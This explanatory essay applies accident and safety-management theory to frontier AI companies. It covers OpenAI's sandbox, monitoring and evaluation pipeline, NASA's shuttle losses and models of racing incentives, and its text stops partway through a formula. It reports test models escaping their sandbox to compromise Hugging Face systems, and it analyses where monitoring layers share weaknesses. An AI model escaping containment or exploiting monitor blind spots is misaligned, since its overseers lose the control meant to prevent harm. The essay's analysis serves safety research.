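# Why AI safety protocols fail in practice: motivation, foresight and the gap between designed safeguards and their operation

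## What AI safety protocols are and where they can break down

An AI safety protocol is a set of rules, technical safeguards and assigned duties meant to prevent or limit harm from an AI system. A safeguard is a single protective measure, such as a monitor, an access limit or a required review. Several of the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models, outline their protocols in published frontier safety policies, which require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that, although each company takes its own approach, the policies have much in common, including timetables for testing, conditions for halting development, and some form of internal and outside oversight.

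People then have to carry out the policy, often under pressure from a deadline or a competitor, and the result can differ a great deal from the plan. In 2026, for example, OpenAI models being tested got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The question of why safeguards fail when people operate them is much older than AI, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from research on nuclear plants, hospitals, oil platforms and railways.

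### One model's path through a company

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for a reader to follow a single model through them. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the stages. Much of the detail below comes from a Japanese news summary of that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Training gives the model its abilities. In one form of it, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks over and over and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. Often the model works as an agent, meaning that it pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line, and no person looks at the steps one by one. The main safeguard at this stage is the sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI leans on it because, by its own account, it cannot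 yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. (Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.)

The next safeguard after the sandbox is monitoring, which means checking what a model does, and its written reasoning where available, so that someone can step in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's current system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which is a demanding rule for a team that wants its run to finish. A central control can cut off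 the model's output within 35 seconds of the order, 日本時事新聞 reports.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to running such tests before deployment and using the scores as proxies for levels of risk. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model, though OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. A low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, while a high score leads evaluators to look for further evidence, for instance from outside experts. The company treats any one result as a lower bound, since better tools or techniques may draw more out of the same model. Evaluators often run these tests with some safeguards off to see the model's full ability, which makes them more reliant on the sandbox to contain it.

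Company leaders then decide how to respond to the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of them called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership, which is also responsible for the company's products and schedule, makes the final decision to approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, the company may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must already be in place during development.

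Next, employees start using the model in their own work, outside the sandbox. It can now reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure, which OpenAI calls a major change in risk. Staff must therefore test the model's alignment, and how easily monitors can follow its behaviour, before employees start using it this way. Afterwards, classifiers (programs that recognise and block dangerous requests) and monitoring provide most of the protection. OpenAI also generally requires employees who use its coding agent to run an automatic reviewer that refers risky actions back to them for a decision.

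Public release brings far more users, some of them hostile, so OpenAI runs further evaluations, publishes the results, and has outside parties test its most capable models. Afterwards, AI agents and human reviewers search for misuse, sometimes across several accounts.

An incident response plan sets out what to do if something goes wrong at any stage. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press among the ways it may learn of an incident. Staff judge how severe the event is, notify the right teams, contain it, look for the root cause and work out whether the law requires a report. The commitment to a review afterwards is weaker, since the company "may" hold a retrospective "if needed".

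### Designed procedure and actual practice

The last few paragraphs describe procedures as designed, which can differ from how people actually work. French-speaking ergonomists were already separating *travail prescrit* (prescribed work) from *travail réalisé* (work carried out) in 1955, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on industrial safety. Safety researchers now speak of "work as imagined" and "work as done". The best-known statement of the difference is in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on hospitals by Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015). Work as imagined is what should happen under normal conditions, while work as done is what happens as conditions keep changing.

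Hollnagel and colleagues argue that better instructions cannot close this gap, because a complex workplace changes before anyone has finished describing it. An emergency doctor, for example, may have a guideline of fifty or more pages on headache or asthma. A doctor who read and applied all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. Some public health systems have over 2,000 policies in force at once. Staff adjust how they work, and those adjustments explain why the work usually goes well as much as why it sometimes goes badly. Hollnagel and colleagues conclude that managers cannot make work safe by eliminating variation.

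It is less clear how far this applies to an AI company. A network block ought to do the same thing every time, and Hollnagel and colleagues grant that technology can run unaided when its surroundings are fully specified. But people choose which machines the block covers, which jobs get an exception, and how to respond to an alert at night. A gap between the safeguard's design and its operation is likely to arise from those choices.

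The gap between written procedures and practice can be wide even in an industry that takes procedures seriously. *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of the psychologist James Reason's book *The Human Contribution*, reports a survey of about 4,000 people at a petrochemical plant in north-west England. Use of procedures was 80 per cent for jobs critical to safety or quality, 30 per cent for solving problems and 10 per cent for maintenance. More than half of the operators relied on "black books", private notes on how to do the job. So did 51 per cent of the managers, which suggests that working outside the official procedures was not confined to the shop floor.

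### Four ways a protocol can fail

When harm follows, or nearly follows, the protocol may have failed in any of four ways.

- The rules do not cover the situation. An office fire plan sends everyone down the stairs and has no provision for the colleague who uses a wheelchair.
- A safeguard exists but is not running. Someone has wedged open a heavy fire door because it slows people down, an example from *Rasmussen and practical drift*.
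- Someone sees a warning and does not act on it. A driver notices the oil light and decides to deal with it after the trip.
- Everyone follows the rules and it is still not enough. A cyclist with a helmet, good lights and the right of way gets hit anyway.

In real cases, it can be hard to tell which part of a protocol failed. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. This may have been a failure to run a required safeguard, but if the rules never required monitoring for the other runs, the gap was in the rules.

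The right repair depends on which diagnosis is correct. A new rule fills a gap in the rules, but it doesn't help when nobody switched on a monitor or the people on duty explained away an alarm, and it can do harm. Reason describes how organisations add a prohibition after each accident, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years while the actions needed to finish the job stay the same. Eventually workers can't do the job without breaking a rule. British Rail, for example, forbade its shunters, the workers who couple wagons, to stand between moving wagons. Some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met. The shunters therefore stood between them, and in the railway's last years an unacceptable number died doing it each year.

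### Slips, mistakes and violations

The four ways of failing describe what happened to the protocol, but not what the people involved meant to do. Reason's classification, set out in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, starts from that intention. If the action did not go as the person planned, the error is a slip or, where memory failed, a lapse. For example, a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5, or a nurse gives a dose late. If the action went as planned but the plan was wrong for the goal, the error is a mistake, as when a physician applies the wrong formula to adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rule. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, also distinguishes unintended errors from deliberate deviations.

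An engineer at an AI company might mistype an address in a network setting (a slip), forget to turn a monitor back on after a test (a lapse), or dismiss a real alert because it resembles last week's false one (a mistake). An engineer who leaves the monitor off because the run is already late commits a violation. All four can leave a model without a working safeguard. Training and warnings may help with some of them, but warning engineers about discipline won't stop them from mistyping addresses.

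It would be easy to take "violation" as a synonym for recklessness. Reason separates several kinds:

- Routine violations cut a corner out of habit, in a workplace that seldom punishes violations or rewards compliance.
- Optimising violations serve some private aim such as excitement or relief from boredom.
- Necessary violations, like the shunters', come from a workplace in which the task and the rule are incompatible.
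- Exceptional violations happen in unfamiliar circumstances for which people have little training or guidance.

He also asks whether the rule itself was any good. Breaking a bad rule can be correct. When fire broke out on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, for example, the emergency procedure was for the crew to gather in the accommodation block, and most of those who did so died. A group of divers disobeyed, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived.

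Breaking a rule is reckless in the ordinary sense only if the rule is sound and the person sees the danger but goes ahead anyway for convenience or a thrill. Most violations don't meet that standard, since people generally expect no harm, often from having broken the rule before without any. Reason adds that breaking the rule may do no damage by itself but leaves less room for the next error, as speeding does for a driver who then misjudges a distance.

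He supports this with a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform. A model with four factors explained 64 per cent of the variation in rule-breaking: whether people expected to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity to work in a better way, how competent they felt, and how well the work had been planned. A second model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, explained 20 per cent. Together, the two models explained only 67 per cent. The comparison somewhat overstates the first model's advantage, because asking people whether they expect to break a rule comes close to measuring the behaviour itself. Even so, the result gives little support for responding to every breach with closer supervision and stiffer penalties.

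### Motivation, foresight and resistance to rules

Three broad causes may explain why a protocol that looks sound on paper fails in use. One is motivation. Reason writes that for an individual, the benefits of skipping a rule are immediate and the drawbacks seem remote. A company faces a similar trade-off on a larger scale. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and reports that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such costs add to production pressure, which comes from schedules, budgets or rivals and makes safety work look like delay. Shortcuts that do no visible harm then come to seem acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan named normalization of deviance.

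A protocol can fail even when everyone wants it to work, because the people who write it can only provide for situations they know about or can imagine. Some industries deal with this by requiring a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration. It admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

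The remaining cause is resistance to outside rules. A company that writes its own protocol can also loosen it, and outsiders may never find out. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore argue that independent auditors should compare a company's practice with its stated policy, and examine internal use and decision-making as well as released models. They accept that companies have legitimate secrets, so reluctance to give auditors access doesn't prove bad faith. In November 2026, OpenAI began a trial with four outside organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but the trial appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

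The evidence on these causes is uneven. Formal models can show when a race between companies would reward skimping on safety, but not that any particular company did so. Experiments can isolate a single pressure, but usually on volunteers with little at stake. Forecasts test foresight fairly directly if someone wrote them down before the event. The history of regulation records what companies supported, opposed and changed.

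Accident inquiries and company incident reports are the sources closest to the events, but both need careful reading. Investigators who look for broken rules after a disaster will nearly always find some. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's warning that just as many deviations may precede a safe outcome, which nobody investigates. Incident reports from AI companies have a further weakness, because the company that ran the safeguards usually also decides how much to publish about their failure.

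## Theories of how organisations drift into accidents

An investigator who finds a broken rule after a disaster still has to show that breaking it contributed. That takes a theory of how accidents happen. Safety researchers have developed several, mainly by studying nuclear plants, spacecraft, ships and weapons. Some believe that a well-run organisation can keep a dangerous technology safe for decades, while others believe that some technologies will eventually fail however well people run them.

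### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow sorted technologies by two properties. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can usually fix a problem in one department before it spreads. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such a system small failures will eventually combine into a serious accident. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

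Perrow also thought the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Unplanned interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow a central plan immediately and exactly. He doubted any organisation could do both. Extra safeguards may not solve the problem either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

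*Organizational Risks*, part of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, applies Perrow's argument to AI developers and gives a small example from OpenAI, where researchers were using human ratings to train a language model to write pleasant text. During a code clean-up, someone accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The raters correctly followed their instructions to give obscene text low marks, but because of the reversed sign, those marks trained the model to write more of it. Training ran overnight and nobody stopped it.

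### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

Perrow's accidents take people by surprise, but NASA had known for years about damage to the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint was sealed by two rubber O-rings, which had come back damaged from 14 of the 24 earlier flights, according to *Rasmussen and practical drift*. A presidential commission concluded that NASA's managers had overridden worried engineers and broken internal rules to launch on time.

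Diane Vaughan set out to study the Challenger accident as a case of misconduct. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she checked the three most controversial rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules each time. For example, the commission that investigated the accident had been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a launch constraint that NASA had imposed because of O-ring damage. At NASA, a launch constraint meant that an item needed an extra review before flight, and a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception after that review. Vaughan started again, using more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and transcripts of 160 official interviews, and concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

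She found a sequence of five steps that NASA repeated from launch to launch:

1. A booster comes back with damage that the design did not predict, a signal of potential danger.
2. Officials formally acknowledge the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. Officials formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies again.

If the flight went well, the damage that officials had just accepted became the standard for the next review. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers accept 1 millimetre of erosion after the first damaged flight, and at each later review accept a fifth more than the time before. Each increase looks small, but after five more reviews they accept about 2.5 millimetres on a part that should not have eroded at all. The first acceptance therefore matters most, because it replaces the original standard with a precedent.

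The warnings also looked less alarming at the time than they do now. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes three kinds of misleading signal:

- Mixed signals were damage followed by several clean flights, which suggested that the latest fix had worked.
- A weak signal came in January 1985, when a shuttle that had stood through three freezing nights returned with the worst damage so far. Engineers thought such a run of cold unlikely to happen again in Florida, so they did not hurry to collect data on temperature.
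- Routine signals came from mid-1985, when every flight had erosion. This reassured the engineers. A new method of seating the rings made erosion more likely, so the damage was what they expected.

The decision not to hurry over the temperature data mattered a year later, on the evening before Challenger's launch, when 34 people at three sites held a teleconference about the forecast cold. Engineers from the contractor, Morton Thiokol, advised against flying, but they had no test results showing how cold affected erosion. All but two of the engineers agreed that the analysis was flawed and unlikely to convince the managers. The same engineers had recommended flying in earlier reviews, so they were arguing against their own precedents. Each time NASA accepted the damage, people had less reason to gather the evidence that a later objector would need.

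Vaughan still holds production pressure partly to blame. Congress had funded the shuttle on the understanding that frequent flights would help to pay for it, and engineers took the schedule for granted without anyone having to bully them. One manager told her that he had spent far more time on parachute problems than on O-ring erosion, because a booster that sank cost money and an eroded O-ring did not. But she gives a good reason to think the managers sincerely believed the morning launch was safe. If they had not, they could have launched that afternoon, when the forecast was for 40 to 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

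Vaughan also asked why nobody outside the project stopped it. She argues that the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was, which she calls structural secrecy. Concealment could not explain the inaction, because everyone at NASA knew about the damage. At the lowest level of review, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the time the assessment reached the top, it was two pages long, took ten minutes and left out the doubtful data. NASA's outside safety panel inspected only occasionally, and heard about a problem only if the engineers had already called it serious.

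### Columbia

On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing all seven crew. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes NASA's handling of foam strikes as following much the same steps as its handling of the O-rings. The shuttle's designers expected no foam debris, but NASA expected some damage to the heat-resistant tiles on every flight, which made it easy to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter. Staff came to call them "in-family", meaning within past experience. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster. Managers gave this event a lower classification than earlier ones of its kind, then postponed the deadline for corrective action until after Columbia's flight.

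Before Challenger, engineers wrote a series of increasingly worried memos. The board that investigated the Columbia accident found no such series about the foam. By then, the belief that foam was harmless was so settled that few people saw anything to warn about, which is important for anyone who relies on staff to speak up.

After the Challenger accident, NASA replaced managers, reviewed its list of critical parts and created a headquarters safety office. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why this was not enough. The office lacked the direct authority that the commission investigating the accident had called for, and each space centre's safety staff still got their funding from the activities they were checking. Later budget decisions undid other improvements that had worked for a time.

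Columbia supports Vaughan's theory less strongly than it seems to, because the same person identified the pattern in both accidents. Vaughan worked for the board that investigated Columbia and wrote the chapter of its report that compares the accident with Challenger.

### Pressure towards the edge

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen wanted a model that would fit any workplace. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), he describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the organisation goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or accidents happen. Managers push work away from the financial boundary, and workers look for easier ways to do it. People constantly vary their methods a little, more or less at random, but under these two pressures the variations add up to a drift towards the accident boundary.

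An organisation can drift into an accident without anyone intending it. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money or time. None of them could see how their decisions combined, and eventually one ordinary lapse was enough to capsize the ship.

Rasmussen's model casts doubt on some popular remedies. If managers widen the safety margin, people may use it up, as he suggests drivers do when they get better brakes. A safety campaign counters the drift only while the campaign lasts. Rasmussen prefers to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. That advice is hard to follow at an AI company, where nobody knows precisely when an AI model becomes too capable for its sandbox.

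### Layers of defence

Most hazardous industries try to protect themselves from drift with several safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. James Reason compared such defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and harm occurs when the holes line up. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random and line up by chance.

The value of several layers depends heavily on whether they fail for separate reasons. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards, and each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

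0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now suppose there is also a shared cause, such as a faulty network setting, that disables all three at once and occurs 1 time in 1,000. The chance of total failure becomes

0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001, or about one in a thousand.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It makes the combined defence a thousand times more likely to fail, yet someone who tested the safeguards one at a time would hardly notice, because each would fail about 1.1 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. Adding another safeguard of the same quality would cut the risk to about one in 100,000 if the shared cause didn't affect it, but would make almost no difference if it did. Finding out what the safeguards have in common is therefore more useful than continuing to add to them.

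Engineers, for example, tolerated erosion of the first O-ring for years because they believed that the second would hold if the first failed. The Columbia board calls that assumption erroneous. The rings were made of the same rubber and sat in the same joint, so both were stiff on a cold morning.

OpenAI's monitoring system has a similar dependence, because the automated investigators and the staff rely on the small detectors to pass cases on. If the detectors miss a breach, nobody will hear of it by this route. The later stages help weed out false alarms, but the three stages together don't give the company three independent chances to catch a breach.

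A shared cause can also be organisational. Rasmussen points out that when one layer of defence lapses, nothing visible happens because the others are still there, so nobody learns that the safety margin has shrunk. If the whole company is under pressure to save money, several layers may weaken together while the people responsible for each assume that the others are sound. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Swiss cheese model for treating failure as random when it depends on how the system is built. This criticism is fair of the usual diagram but less fair of Reason's own work, which traced many of the holes to earlier decisions by managers and designers.

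### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, goes further and argues that an accident can happen even when every component works as its designers specified. She defines a hazard as a state of the system that can lead to a loss, and safety as the job of controlling the system so that it stays out of such states. Everyone from the regulator to the operator shares in that control, and they need the authority to act, up-to-date information and a correct understanding of what the system is doing. In her account, accidents happen when one of these is missing.

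The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, is one of her examples. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs, the movement probably produced a brief signal in the landing sensors. The software treated the signal as touchdown and switched off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. Engineers knew the sensors might behave this way, and the software met its written requirements, but the people who wrote those requirements had not allowed for the signal.

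An analyst applying Leveson's approach to OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts would ask what the people on call can see, whether they can stop the run without asking the manager whose deadline depends on it, and how they would know it had stopped. Questions like these can be answered before anything goes wrong, but the answers don't show how likely an accident is, so a company can't tell from them which weakness to repair first.

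### Organisations with few accidents

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts and Todd La Porte, investigated why some organisations run hazardous systems for years with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power as examples.

According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of the research, staff in these organisations treat small irregularities as conditions that need attention, use overlapping checks, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find someone to blame. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who turned the research into advice for managers, call this a "preoccupation with failure". The researchers also had an answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine operations, but in an emergency whoever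 knows most about the problem makes the decisions, whatever their rank. Training lets the crew switch between these arrangements.

The researchers chose these organisations largely for their good records, but a good record can mislead. A researcher choosing this way in 1985 might well have picked NASA, whose shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. If the true risk of disaster had been 1 in 50 per flight, NASA would still have had a 62 per cent chance of such a record. Even at 1 in 10, the chance would have been about 8 per cent.

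The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to test the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He chose a case that should have favoured the high-reliability school. The armed forces had money, discipline, backup systems and strong reasons to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever detonated by accident. If that school was right, the archives should have shown few dangerous near misses and steady learning from them.

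Sagan found many near misses. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which signalled pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. Someone stopped them on the runway. The alarm system, itself a safeguard, had nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air through a connection that nobody had planned, which is the sort of event that Perrow described. Sagan also found that officials often had reasons to hide or play down such events, so the organisation learned less from them than it could have.

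Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. La Porte replied that Sagan had set up a straw man, because the Berkeley researchers had described the conditions for unusually good performance and had never promised that accidents would not happen. The record can't settle the matter, because a near miss shows both that small failures combined in an unforeseen way and that somebody caught them in time.

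### Whether the theories can be refuted

Perrow's central claim is hard to refute because it doesn't say when an accident will happen. After any number of safe years, his defenders can say that the accident is still to come. It's easier to test the comparative claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have more such accidents than other systems with similar use. Commercial aviation is a difficult case for that claim, since flying became much safer over decades in which aircraft became more complex. A fair test would also require classifying the systems before any accident, because it's easy to judge a system complex after it has failed.

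Vaughan's theory implies that organisations loosen their written standards after uneventful operation, and it could be disproved by records showing that the standards held firm until the accident. Showing that the loosening caused the accident is harder, because many organisations relax rules without having one. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues, in a passage quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, that adjustment at work is normally a "drift to success", in which people learn to handle uncertainty. Some of NASA's precedents may have been sensible updates, and the five steps give no way to tell these from dangerous ones.

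The same people at NASA, working to the same tight schedule, normalised some defects and refused to normalise others. The Columbia board notes that the agency stopped flying, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracks in metal parts. The board's explanation is that these defects could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle, while problems with foam and O-rings seemed to be minor nuisances. This gives the theory a prediction that someone could check in advance: organisations will get used to ambiguous problems that seem minor, and will keep stopping for obviously dangerous ones.

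Researchers can test Rasmussen's model by measuring whether people use up a safety margin that managers have added. But Rasmussen also claims that if one trigger had not set off a particular accident, another very likely would have later. Investigators cannot check this claim, because a particular accident happens only once.

Accident reports are weaker evidence for all of these theories than their number suggests. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that the assumptions in an accident model shape how investigators carry out the analysis, and so influence what they find. The domino model of the 1930s attributes accidents mostly to the person who made the error. An investigator who starts from the Swiss cheese model looks for weak defences and poor management decisions, and will generally find them. An estimate of how often two particular safeguards fail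 together is much more useful than the Swiss cheese diagram, because the estimate could turn out to be wrong, whereas the diagram is compatible with any accident. Leveson's approach is closer to a method than to a theory, so the fair test is whether people who use it find hazards that others miss. Proponents of high-reliability theory could test it by measuring organisations' habits first and counting their accidents afterwards.

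### Applying the theories to AI companies

In 2023, *Organizational Risks* used the Challenger accident to argue that disasters happen even without competitive pressure, since the space race had largely faded by 1986. Vaughan's evidence suggests a different lesson, because NASA had no urgent rival but still had to keep to a schedule to secure its budget.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to apply this research to AI companies. They identify four mechanisms that make organisations drift, drawing on the wider literature and their study of Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. They argue that all four now operate at once in frontier AI companies, and that a company could complete all its safety processes and still be heading for disaster. The table compares their evidence with the kind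 of record that would show each mechanism more directly.

| Mechanism | Evidence that Barkett and colleagues give | More direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China | Internal records of a release that went ahead because a test would have delayed it |
| False assurance from past success | Companies treat good test scores and uneventful releases as signs of safety | A safety requirement that became looser after uneventful releases |
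| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned in protest, and test findings may lack the authority to change a decision | A warning that staff wrote down and the decision-makers never received |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Companies write, apply and enforce their own policies | A check that outsiders used to make and no longer do |

Barkett and colleagues mostly give evidence of conditions in which drift would be likely. They claim that AI companies, like NASA, now make the cautious side prove its case, but three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, before any of today's frontier models existed. At least one published rule, OpenAI's 30-minute rule, instead puts the burden of proof on teams that want to carry on after an alert. Only internal records could show whether teams keep to the rule under pressure.

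"Erosion" is also an odd word for the state of oversight. Barkett and colleagues call AI governance "embryonic", and outsiders can hardly lose independence they never had. The paper cites the Hugging Face incident as proof that the danger is real. The incident shows that OpenAI's containment failed, but only a history of earlier decisions could show that people had grown used to lower standards.

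Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that resignations and revised safety policies could equally be signs that organisations are learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. They chose their three disasters partly because the documents are available, whereas organisations that have not had a disaster keep such documents private. Vaughan could reconstruct NASA's decisions because a presidential commission had the power to demand the papers.

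Kroll and colleagues point out that a system built from safe components can still be unsafe. A model can score well on every safety test and a filter can block what its designers meant it to block, yet the two may still cause harm when a particular customer uses them. The "AUC" in the paper's title is the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a model performs. Kroll and colleagues argue that no score of this kind can establish safety. They also reject the idea of risk "from AI" as such and attribute risk to the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines. One can accept their argument about components without going that far, since a model's own abilities affect how much the rest of the arrangement has to withstand.

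They are also sceptical of easy organisational remedies. A company can't simply install a safety culture, and an official critic with no independence or influence only gives the appearance of scrutiny. At Silicon Valley Bank, a stress test run by the risk department showed that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. It collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen.

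Kroll and colleagues take their most practical example from the software industry. Google and other companies give an online service an "error budget", an amount of failure that leaders agree in advance to tolerate. A target of 99.9 per cent availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a team uses up its budget, it should stop launching new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can overrule this, but doing so requires a written review and is meant to be uncomfortable. Setting the limit in advance addresses the weakness at NASA, where each launch reopened the question of how much damage was acceptable. Kroll and colleagues caution that error budgets depend on leaders committing in advance to value a reputation for reliability over the short-term pressure to ship products. They argue that where safety conflicts with a company's interests, the commitment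 has to come from outside, for instance through regulation.

Like Barkett and colleagues, they work by analogy. They pick their lessons from known disasters and illustrate them with AI examples, but do not measure how common the same faults are in AI companies that have had no disaster. For instance, they state in their table that safety review at AI companies lacks veto power. This is true of OpenAI's written procedure, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership decides, but one company's rules do not show that the same is true across AI companies.

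Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test whether AI companies are drifting, rather than rely on analogy. Frontier safety policies are public, and companies revise them. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new information about safety and make thresholds more precise or more demanding, whereas if they are drifting, revisions should follow events such as a rival's release and make the wording more permissive. Researchers could code each revision and compare its date with both kinds of event. They would need to judge the wording without knowing the date, because they might otherwise see drift where they expected it. A rival's new model may also count as both kinds of event, since it can bring new evidence of danger as well as new competition.

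## Models of the incentive to cut corners

In the accidents that Vaughan and Rasmussen studied, people mostly did not see how much danger they were accepting. But a company that understands the danger fairly well may also skip a safety step, because skipping it is profitable. Economists and game theorists have modeled when this is profitable, often using invented numbers.

### One firm's calculation

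Suppose a firm can save an amount S by leaving out a safety step. There is a chance p that someone will catch it, in which case it pays a penalty F. Leaving out the step also adds q to the chance of an accident, which would cost the firm L. A firm that cares only about its expected profit skips the step when

S > pF + qL.

Take an invented case in which skipping a test saves $2 million. The firm has a 1 in 10 chance of paying a $1 million fine, and it adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. The firm would bear 5 per cent of that harm, or $500 million. Its expected cost is

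0.1 × $1 million + 0.001 × $500 million = $0.6 million,

so it skips the test and expects to come out $1.4 million ahead. Society as a whole expects to lose 0.001 × $10 billion, or $10 million, which is five times what the firm saved.

Better inspection alone would not change the firm's decision. Even if inspectors were certain to catch a skipped test, the expected cost of skipping it would rise only to $1.5 million. A fine of $15 million would make the firm indifferent between running the test and skipping it. So would bearing 19 per cent of the harm, but a firm worth less than $1.9 billion could not pay that much. The decision also depends heavily on q, the added risk, which is usually a guess. If the firm's engineers put it at 1 in 250 instead of 1 in 1,000, the firm should run the test, and there may be no data to show which figure is right.

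### Racing to be first

Competition raises S, because a delay may now lose the firm its lead as well as money. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this for AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and a number µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

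A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team sees a rival's success as no better than a disaster. µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, a team gains little by dropping precautions, because differences in skill usually decide the race.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

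s = µ/(en),

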